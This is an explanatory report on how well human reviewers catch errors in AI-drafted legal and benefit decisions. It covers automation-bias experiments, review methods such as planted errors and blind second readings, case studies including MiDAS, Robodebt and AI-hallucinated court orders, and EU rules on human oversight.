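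The assistant's recommendations were wrong for about 7% of the requirements. The July version reports how often students accepted wrong advice, which the May version did not. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some, including on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues found this pattern across several requirements, usually in a few cases each. The benefits of following correct advice outweighed the harm from accepting wrong advice.

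The paper plots these results by requirement but gives no overall catch rate, and it doesn't separate the assistant's false alarms from the defects it missed. The two kinds of error can affect how carefully a student checks. If the assistant wrongly reports that there is no evidence of the debtor's address, a student may search the file and find it. The student has less reason to keep looking when the assistant wrongly marks the address as proved and highlights a plausible quotation, and that mistake would harm the debtor.

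The students also worked under easier conditions than the court's staff. They had a checklist and more than twice the staff's average time, and they used the tool for only one session. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely on the tool too much or too little over months of use. They are planning a year-long study with the court.

Even without the assistant, the students caught eight of the 11 defects serious enough for refusal, compared with nine for students who had it. The court had caught none of the six such defects in its sample of 92 requests. The samples aren't strictly comparable, but this suggests that a checklist and a few more minutes might help the court at least as much as the AI would.

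### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Experiments outside law measure automation bias more directly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 76%. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

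Explanations didn't solve the problem. Written reasoning made participants more likely to accept wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect. When shown only written reasoning, the tutors no longer did detectably better than the other participants. This is worrying for law because a draft decision normally comes with written reasons. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reviews similar earlier findings that ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answer was wrong, and that people answering medical questions checked facts less when they had access to AI.

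The layout of the screen can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. People corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If officials can approve a draft with one click but must write three paragraphs to change it, their agency should expect fewer corrections. The agency could reduce the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether they approve the draft or change it.

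Links to the original documents seem more promising than explanations, at least for some kinds of error. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated summaries or highlighting. According to Worledge and colleagues, highlighting cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Unlike highlighting, a summary doesn't keep the original words in front of the reader, which is also the concern about the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

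But a link can support a claim only if a particular passage proves it. In Los Angeles, the assistant significantly reduced students' errors about payment dates, balances and addresses, which they could check against a quoted line. Checking the chain of ownership required more reasoning, because a debt may pass through several companies and each transfer needs evidence. Students found only half of the six defects in the chain, with or without the assistant. Links also help little with omissions, because there is no passage to highlight.

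Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty has had mixed results. Saka cites one group of researchers who caution that giving reviewers a set of possible answers doesn't automatically improve their decisions. Another group found that people made more accurate decisions with sets from conformal prediction, which grow when the model is less certain, than with sets of a fixed size. Both findings are about choosing from a list of answers. With a ten-page draft, a reviewer couldn't tell from a single score of 0.85 which sentence to doubt.

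The Los Angeles experiment didn't test the effect of time pressure, because both groups had the same time limit. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit might increase the assistant's advantage in finding defects, since people without it would have less time to search. A tighter limit could also increase automation bias, because checking a highlighted quotation in context takes time.

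These results leave a wide range of plausible miss rates for the workflows in earlier sections. Saka's tuned system would send reviewers about 120 wrong outputs per 1,000 cases. If the reviewers missed 16% of them, as the students with the assistant did with defects, about 19 would remain. If they missed 66%, as the tutors did, about 79 would remain. Neither miss rate comes from judges checking AI drafts, so an agency would need to measure how often its own reviewers miss errors.

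### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

A second reader might catch errors that a careless first reviewer misses. The largest test of this idea in law did not involve AI. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans whose benefit claims, mostly for disability compensation, were denied. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for "quality review" by a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

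Random selection made the reviewed and unreviewed decisions comparable. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often those appeals succeeded. The estimates were precise, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

The attorneys had also approved many decisions that didn't survive an appeal. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019), when they had judged a decision free of error and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back for a further hearing nearly three-quarters of the time. The share of all approved decisions that were flawed may be lower, because veterans and their lawyers presumably appeal the weakest ones.

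One reason was the Board's narrow definition of an error. Board officials said the attorneys look only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for the judges' discretion, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Most of the team and its chief must agree before an error counts. The court applies a broader standard. About three-quarters of its reasons for sending cases back concerned inadequate explanations in the Board's decisions.

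The incentives also worked against finding errors. The Board used the results to calculate the accuracy rate it reported to Congress, which was 91–95%, and every error the attorneys flagged lowered that rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* concludes that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers with "the appearance of accuracy". David Ames, the paper's first author, had run the Board's quality review office.

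An accuracy rate of 91–95% means the attorneys flagged only five to nine drafts in every 100. Even if the judges had corrected all of those, the review could have improved at most 9% of the decisions it covered. The rest would have gone out unchanged, including many that the court would later send back.

It isn't clear that the judges corrected these errors. A judge could decline to fix an error the team had flagged, and Curda reported that the Board didn't monitor whether anyone had corrected it. In fiscal year 2022, attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled decisions under the newer appeals process, but the Board couldn't show how many of those errors had reached veterans. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), which tracks the Board's response to the recommendations, says that by June 2024 the Board had started requiring judges to state in writing whether they agreed and whether they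 were addressing the error.

The programme failed even though expert attorneys read a random selection of decisions. An agency that copies it for AI drafts could also fail if its second readers define error narrowly or if nobody has to act on what they find. The appeal court found many mistakes in the same decisions, so the programme's failure doesn't show that second readers are unable to find them.

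### Planted errors

An agency can test its reviewers by giving them drafts that contain known mistakes and counting how many they catch. It could take old files with agreed outcomes, change a date in one draft, misstate a ruling in another and remove an important document from the summary in a third. Counting each type of mistake separately would show, for example, whether reviewers catch wrong dates but overlook omissions.

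*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) applied this method to AI models instead of people. Eight models acted as judges and received the correct record along with a lawyer's arguments containing a planted error. They adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. But by default they explicitly corrected it in only 9%, and in 25% when the instructions said this was their duty. A model can avoid the error by luck or by remembering the case, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that the models checked the record. The same problem would arise with people, so a test should ask reviewers to identify the mistake.

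Small tests give imprecise results. An official who catches seven out of ten planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If the official catches 35 out of 50, the interval narrows to 55–82%. Fifty planted errors may be too many for one official, but an agency could combine results across a team.

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual. Mixing drafts with planted mistakes into the ordinary queue avoids this, but the agency then needs a reliable way to keep those mistakes from reaching real applicants. The safest method is to use copies of closed files that the system can't turn into decision letters.

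Planted errors might also work as training. In a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, those who had previously encountered invented citations reported checking AI output more often. This is weak evidence, because the students described their own habits and those who check more are more likely to discover invented citations. But showing officials the planted errors they missed takes little effort, and a second round would show whether it helped.

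### Blind second readings

Planted errors may differ from the ones a model really makes. A blind second reading avoids this problem. Another reviewer works on the same case without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions, and the agency then compares the errors that each has found. If the first reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and they have $m$ in common, the total number of errors is roughly:

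$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two officials read the same 200 drafts. The first finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The estimated total is 40 errors, so the first official caught about 75% of them and the second about 60%. Neither official found the remaining four or so.

The formula assumes that the officials work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, both will tend to notice an obviously wrong date and miss a subtle omission. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low, so the real catch rates are probably lower than the formula's estimates.

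The quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals began with the judge's draft, so they weren't blind in this sense. The Los Angeles audit came closer because students assessed each file independently. For each requirement, pairs of students agreed on 88–100% of the decisions, but much of that agreement was easy to reach because most requirements were satisfied. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where it could be calculated. Even careful readers with detailed instructions disagreed about some defects, so an agency needs a way to settle such disagreements before it counts anyone's mistakes.

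Each reading also took a student an average of 14 minutes, so three readings of a case took about 42 minutes, more than ten times as long as the court's staff spend. An agency would have time to do this only for a random sample of cases.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads the file and writes down a provisional answer before opening the AI's draft can compare the two. In two experiments, a supposed AI system helped participants judge defendants accused of various crimes. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before giving their own judgment.

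For legal drafts, this order should also help with omissions, because an official who has read the file may notice that the draft never mentions the second doctor's letter. But it gives up much of the time the draft was supposed to save. A sensible compromise might be to require it for high-stakes cases and a random sample of others.

Using AI in the early stages can be better than keeping it out. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised experiment in which about 100 law students wrote a legal memo in several steps. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and the other used it only for the final edit. Those who had AI help in analysing the sources did better on that step and on the next, which everyone completed without AI.

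At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strong ones got worse, so a good independent answer doesn't fully protect people from accepting bad changes. But part of this pattern could be chance. Some of the best first memos will have been marked generously and some of the worst harshly, so their marks would tend to move towards the average on a second marking. There was no comparison group revising without AI to rule this out. An agency that asks officials to decide first should save the provisional answer and require a reason for any change, so it can check whether the changes were improvements.

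### Training, reading times and override logs

Training people to use a tool doesn't necessarily teach them to find its mistakes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training designed for it, the assistant with general training on technology and law, or the general training alone. The tailored course made judges more likely to adopt the tool. The Decoder reports that the course consisted of six 90-minute lectures and that the trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases per district each year. The tool cites Pakistani laws and rulings in its answers, so judges can check its claims, but higher use and faster decisions don't show how carefully they do so. A course meant to improve review should be evaluated by how many errors its participants catch.

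Software can record how long a reviewer spends on a file and which documents they open. At four minutes for 55 pages, staff in Los Angeles spend about four seconds on each page, so they can't be reading most of the file. A log showing that an official approved a refusal without opening the medical evidence would be just as revealing. Long reading times are much weaker evidence of careful review, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else. If managers set a minimum time, some officials will wait until it has passed and then click.

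Like VioGén's 95% agreement rate, a log with few overrides may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. If an official approves 98% of ordinary drafts but catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the model is probably good. If the same official catches only ten, the approvals are very little evidence of the drafts' quality.

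## Decisions that took effect without a proper check

Correcting a mistake in a decision that has already taken effect can be slow and exhausting. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan, was eligible for the public health insurance programme Medicaid, but the state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. Pradhan, Liss and Wells report in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (2026) that the state reversed the denial only after months of pushback. Although Noon describes herself as "tech-savvy", she wanted to give up several times.

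### How legal effect magnifies a mistake

A binding decision can do harm before anyone reviews it. A judge's bail order can put someone in jail the same day, and an agency may start collecting a debt before the person understands the letter about it. Some legal systems suspend a decision during an appeal, but that protects only people who appeal.

A fraud finding also shifts the burden of proof in practice. The agency needs evidence of fraud to make the finding, but the accused person may then need to produce old payslips to show that there was none. Appeal periods usually start with the decision or the notice of it, and an obvious mistake can become final if the person misses the deadline.

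Other bodies may then rely on the unchecked decision. A licensing board that sees a fraud finding has little reason to reopen it, and a court may cite an earlier ruling without checking the sources behind it. If the original decision is later corrected, the decisions that relied on it don't automatically change.

An error in applying a rule affects more files when it is built into software than when one official makes it, because the software repeats the error in every file it processes until someone notices and repairs it.

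### Michigan: fraud findings without a reviewer

In late 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, and a state report described it as designed to operate without human intervention.

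The agency was under financial pressure at the time. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to University of Michigan STPP (2024), a policy programme.

The state's Auditor General found that MiDAS had approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals. According to FOX 17, this led to false fraud charges and demands for repayment. The system also judged claims dating back to 2007. A September 2014 report by CSG, cited by Government Technology, said these old cases were more complicated, partly because their data had been converted from another format.

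MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% figure seems to cover only findings that MiDAS made alone, so it shouldn't be applied to all 53,633 cases.

| Fraud findings | Known result |
|---|---|
| Made by MiDAS without human backup | 93% wrong in the state's review; about 20,000 people falsely accused |
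| Made with some human involvement (about 28,000) | Error rate "lower" but "still significant" |

The second row comes from Government Technology, which reported it while the agency was still finishing that review. The comparison favours human involvement, but it is much less informative without an exact rate, because either 30% or 70% would fit the description. The two groups may also have contained different kinds of case, and "some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to clicking a button. The comparison therefore does not establish that human review caused the difference.

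Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That figure alone could have exaggerated the problem, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the state's own review later produced almost the same error rate.

The system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, so it falsely accused an average of about 200 people a week. Some faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars. Appeals were a poor safeguard because, according to Open Minds, the agency didn't properly notify accused people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time.

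In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. According to Bridge Michigan, the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017, and the system had wrongly flagged 40,000 people with valid claims. Those affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement.

The failure began with fraud findings that no official reviewed, and defective notices then made the appeal ineffective. A rule flagging every fraud finding for an official would have involved a person before any penalty took effect. But findings with human involvement also contained errors, which suggests that officials would also have needed enough time and evidence to disagree with the software.

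### Robodebt: a wrong rule applied automatically

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation instead of an AI model. The government began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The calculation, called income averaging, worked as follows, according to the technology magazine Information Age:

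1. The welfare department took a person's yearly income from tax records.
2. It divided that income by 26 to estimate what the person had earned each fortnight.
3. It compared the estimate with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

Suppose someone is unemployed for half the year and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their yearly income is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when they truthfully reported earning nothing, and would demand back benefits they were entitled to. Someone disputing such a debt in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

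In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

Appeals didn't stop Robodebt either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government then announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

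Published totals measure different things:

| What the figure counts | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful debts raised, according to Mortgage Business | $1.73 billion | More than 400,000 |
| Money wrongly recovered, according to The New Daily (2023) | More than $750 million | 381,000 |
| Debt notices received, according to Information Age | No total given | 526,000 |

The money recovered averages roughly $2,000 per person. A court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. The Royal Commission's final report in July 2023 called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

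The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the Robodebt report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped only if they could question the method. An official who looked up a person's actual earnings for each fortnight would have found the mistake, but one who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the debt. Officials also received files in the Dutch childcare-benefits case, but this didn't prevent serious harm.

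The main fault in Robodebt was therefore the rule, and the lack of a human check let the department apply it on a huge scale. Appeals failed differently than in Michigan. Tribunals could recognise the fault and correct individual debts, but the department kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

### Two federal court orders released as drafts

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false material. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges to ask what had happened. Their replies describe in unusual detail how unchecked drafts became official rulings.

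| | New Jersey | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Julien Neals | Henry Wingate |
| False material | Two statements that the defendants never made, quotations missing from the cited rulings, and wrong outcomes for past cases | People who weren't parties, a misquoted statute, and declarations from four people with no part in the case |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, using ChatGPT for research | A law clerk, using Perplexity for drafting |
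| Check that was skipped | Several levels of review, including citation checks | Several levels of review, including citation checks |
| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers | The defendants' lawyers |
| Time before withdrawal | 23 days | 3 days |

The New Jersey opinion was in *CorMedix*, an investor lawsuit. The Mississippi order had more immediate consequences because it paused a state law banning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

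Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) both said that someone had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. According to Grassley, Wingate had first described the mistakes as "clerical" in an order of 1 August and added that "No further explanation is warranted". In October, Wingate attributed them to "a lapse in human oversight".

Both judges had a review process, but drafts could leave the queue before a reviewer had checked them. A filing system could prevent this by blocking an order until the judge records that the checks are complete, although a judge could still record checks that nobody had made.

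Judge Neals's ban on generative AI for research and drafting had been verbal. He put it in writing and strengthened the review process. The intern had already broken the verbal ban and the law school's policy, so the stronger review may matter more than the written ban. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, with printed copies of all cited cases attached.

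Printed copies of the cited cases would help with errors like those in New Jersey, where quotations didn't appear in the rulings. They wouldn't reveal the main Mississippi errors, which concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file to catch those errors.

Both judges also removed the flawed text from the public docket, partly to stop people from citing it later. Removal limits how far an error spreads but makes it harder for outsiders to study what went wrong. Wingate noted that a copy remains available as an exhibit to a motion.

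### Invented cases in a divorce order: *Shahid v. Esaam*

In the federal cases, the defendants' lawyers noticed the errors within weeks. A woman in Georgia had to appeal to undo an order based on invented cases. Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, recounts the history in *Shahid v. Esaam*.

The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and served notice by publication, which means announcing the case publicly instead of delivering the papers to the other person. The court granted the divorce in July. The wife had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

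The trial court refused in an order that cited two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. Trial judges in the US often sign orders that a lawyer has drafted, so the judge's role was to review someone else's text.

On appeal, the wife pointed out the invented cases. The husband's lawyer didn't respond to that point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees.

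The appeal could easily have failed, because the wife hadn't provided a transcript of the trial court's hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The invented cases rebutted that presumption because they appeared in the order itself. A wrong inference from a real case might not have been enough to rebut it.

On 30 June 2025, the Court of Appeals cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the husband's lawyer $2,500, the maximum allowed. Twenty months after the wife's request, the court still hadn't decided whether the divorce should stand. The judges suspected that AI had produced the lawyer's filings but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order. The reviewer had missed those cases, and the appeal corrected the error.

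### *FJL v TGO*: can a judge delegate a decision to AI?

The South African case *FJL v TGO* raised the question of whether a litigant has a right to a human judge. Three judges of the High Court in Johannesburg decided the appeal on 31 July 2026, and Wright (2026) wrote for the majority.

A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge (a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench) ordered that the children stay. The father sought to appeal, which normally suspends such an order. The acting judge then gave a second judgment, which contained the false citations, to enforce the order in the meantime.

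The father's lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the judgment shortly before the appeal hearing, and a senior law librarian confirmed them. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations came from rulings other than the ones named. The judgment cited a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. It also attributed some of the incorrect references to the mother's junior lawyer, who hadn't supplied them.

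The father still lost. Wright, joined by Judge Mahosi, held that changing schools during the year would harm the children and that the father was wealthy enough to pay. They declined to address AI. Both sides had agreed that the errors didn't make the order void, so the court could decide whether it was correct.

Judge Opperman agreed with the result but gave separate reasons. Opperman considered AI the most plausible explanation for the fictitious *Lubbe* case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. Opperman explained that invented cases and jumbled quotations aren't law, because other people must be able to find and check a legal source. The father was therefore entitled to a fresh decision under real law, so Opperman reconsidered the evidence and reached the same result as the acting judge.

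Opperman wrote that if a machine had been the "true decision maker", this would have breached the judge's oath of office and section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court. *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, explains that this point isn't binding on later courts because the court didn't need it to decide the case. Opperman accepted that judges may use AI for tasks such as research and drafting support if they verify the output and remain responsible for the judgment.

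India's Supreme Court had taken a stricter approach to false citations four weeks earlier. In a ruling that Opperman quotes, it said that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents didn't affect the outcome. It set the decision aside and sent the case back.

The Indian approach gives judges a stronger reason to check citations, and a litigant doesn't have to prove that a fake case changed the result. But it can make the parties wait for a new decision that reaches the same result. Opperman's approach avoids that delay if the appeal court has the time and evidence to decide the case itself. It seems better for a dispute about where children will go to school this year, provided that someone still investigates the judge. Opperman referred the acting judge, who had not yet had a chance to respond, to the Legal Practice Council.

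If AI did produce the citations, the acting judge was the reviewer who should have caught them. Opperman noted that opposing lawyers would ordinarily expose a fictitious case in another lawyer's filing, but a judge's text doesn't get the same scrutiny. The father's lawyers checked the judgment only after it came out.

The law firm Webber Wentzel doubts that litigants could enforce a right to a human judge, because judicial deliberations are confidential and nobody has to disclose how a judge drafted a ruling. The firm cites media reports that a draft policy from the Office of the Chief Justice would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI. Such a disclosure would give an appeal court something to examine, but the court would still depend on the judge's honesty.

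### Nevada: AI-drafted rulings on unemployment appeals

Nevada has applied AI to appeals of decisions on unemployment benefits. After a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, a Google-run tool reviews the hearing record, documents and relevant law, and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve.

Nevada approved the contract for its AI unemployment appeals tool in August 2024, but accuracy problems delayed the launch. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the launch was due within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion column in the same outlet, says that the agency has since rolled out the tool and that claimants can't opt out.

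This timeline makes the agency's early claims hard to interpret. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, claimed that the tool had already cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. If the tool wasn't yet handling live appeals, those results must have come from tests or projections.

The agency says that the AI drafts a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. It has given different figures for the work without AI:

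| Process | Time per ruling |
|---|---|
| With AI, including review | 15–35 minutes |
| Without AI, range given in 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours |
| Without AI, earlier average reported by The Nevada Independent | 3 hours |

AI could save a lot of time on a three-hour case, but it could make a simple ruling take longer. The review times are the agency's own estimates, made before the launch, not measurements of how long referees spend on live cases.

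Google's contract requires 90% accuracy, meaning that state workers judge nine out of ten rulings to be correct. The state wants higher accuracy than that. At exactly 90%, 100 of every 1,000 appeals would have wrong drafts. With the miss rates of 16% and 66% from the previous section, between 16 and 66 of those drafts would become wrong rulings.

During tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed. The failure to use all the documents is more worrying because reviewers find omissions harder to catch. A referee who conducted the hearing is helped by having heard the evidence before reading the draft, but may still overlook a document that nobody discussed.

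Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust the tool too much. State senator Skip Daly had a similar concern: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." No independent audit appears to have been published, so there is no good evidence yet on whether referees catch the tool's mistakes. Their review is especially important because a claimant who receives a wrong ruling at this stage has already used one appeal.

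### Courts also make mistakes without AI

Courts and agencies make many mistakes without AI, which is the best argument against judging AI by these failures. The Los Angeles court, for example, had granted default judgments with serious defects before researchers tested an AI assistant there. Judges also signed orders drafted by one side's lawyer long before chatbots existed. After the federal rulings were withdrawn, some judges and law professors argued that courts had more to gain from embracing AI than from banning it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

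A hybrid workflow should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. If officials get 10% of claims wrong and a hybrid workflow gets 5% wrong, rejecting the workflow would leave twice as many people with wrong decisions. Nevada could test which makes fewer errors by having experts review AI-assisted and unaided rulings on the same old appeals, without knowing which are which.

Repetition can make software errors easier to repair. If one faulty rule causes 1,000 wrong decisions, an agency can fix the rule and search its records for everyone affected, whereas someone may have to reread every file if the errors come from 50 officials making different mistakes. But Michigan and Australia show how long a repeated error can continue when the agency doesn't look for it or ignores the people who report it. An automated system therefore needs someone who can stop it, reopen past decisions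 and return money without waiting for each person to appeal.

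## What the law counts as human review

A text becomes a judgment when a judge signs it, whether the judge, a clerk, a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it. The Georgia divorce order was binding for that reason, even though it cited invented cases. The signature establishes who is responsible for the decision, but it is weak evidence that the judge made it.

An official who signs 60 AI-drafted benefit refusals in an hour and changes none of them may not have missed anything, because the drafts could all be right. If the model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, there is about a 30% chance that all 60 drafts are right. At 90%, the accuracy Nevada's contract requires, the chance is about 0.2%, so the official has almost certainly signed at least one wrong refusal. Under a law that requires only a signature, the refusals would be accepted in either case.

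### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that includes suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law, like the German provisions on automated tax assessments.

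Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If employees routinely apply a machine's results without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated under Article 22. Otherwise, a click from an employee would be enough to avoid the article. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the review of the 60 refusals would probably fail their test, since nobody can consider all the data in a disability claim in one minute.

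The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

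The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA's formula worked.

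### What SCHUFA means for scores and flags

The ruling concerned a score about a person, while a confidence score is about a model's output. Applying the ruling to a hybrid workflow therefore takes some interpretation, and the answer probably differs between the parts of the workflow:

| Part of the workflow | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| An auto-cleared refusal | Solely automated, however high the confidence score |
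| A proposed refusal that an official almost always follows | Possibly an automated decision, even though an official signs the letter |
| A confidence score shown to the official | Not a decision by itself, but it may make the official rely more on the proposal |
| A flag that only sends the file to an official | Usually not a decision, because it changes nothing for the applicant |
| A flag that stops payments until an official reads the file | Possibly a decision with significant effects |

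The Dutch childcare-benefits model is an example of the last type, because the tax authorities withheld payment before any official had opened the file.

A proposed refusal is less certain to count as a decision in its own right. The gap that concerned the Court arose because SCHUFA, which held the explanation for the score, was a separate organisation from the lender. An agency that runs its own model can't say that somebody else holds the explanation, so a court might see less need to treat its proposal as a decision.

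Whether officials draw strongly on a proposal is partly a question of fact, but it can't be settled from agreement rates alone. The bail judge in Wisconsin usually made the recommended decision even without seeing the recommendation. An agency could run a test like the Wisconsin trial by hiding the model's proposal in a random sample of cases. If officials refuse 30% of claims without the proposal and 31% with it, and mostly the same claims, they are probably deciding for themselves. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

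### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers the design of AI systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
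- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These provisions concern what a reviewer is able to do. The tutors who accepted wrong AI labels 66% of the time could have rejected every one of them, and a warning about automation bias might not have led them to reject more. Article 15 requires the system to be suitably accurate and its instructions to state its accuracy, but the Act doesn't require a similar figure for the reviewer. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where at least two competent people must generally confirm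 a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and several of them appear in the workflows described earlier:

| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts | Yes |
| Doing the same in arbitration, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties | Yes |
| Assessing whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits | Yes |
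| Assessing the risk that someone will reoffend | Yes |
| Anonymising judgments or handling communication between court staff | No |
| Indexing, searching or translating case files | Usually not |

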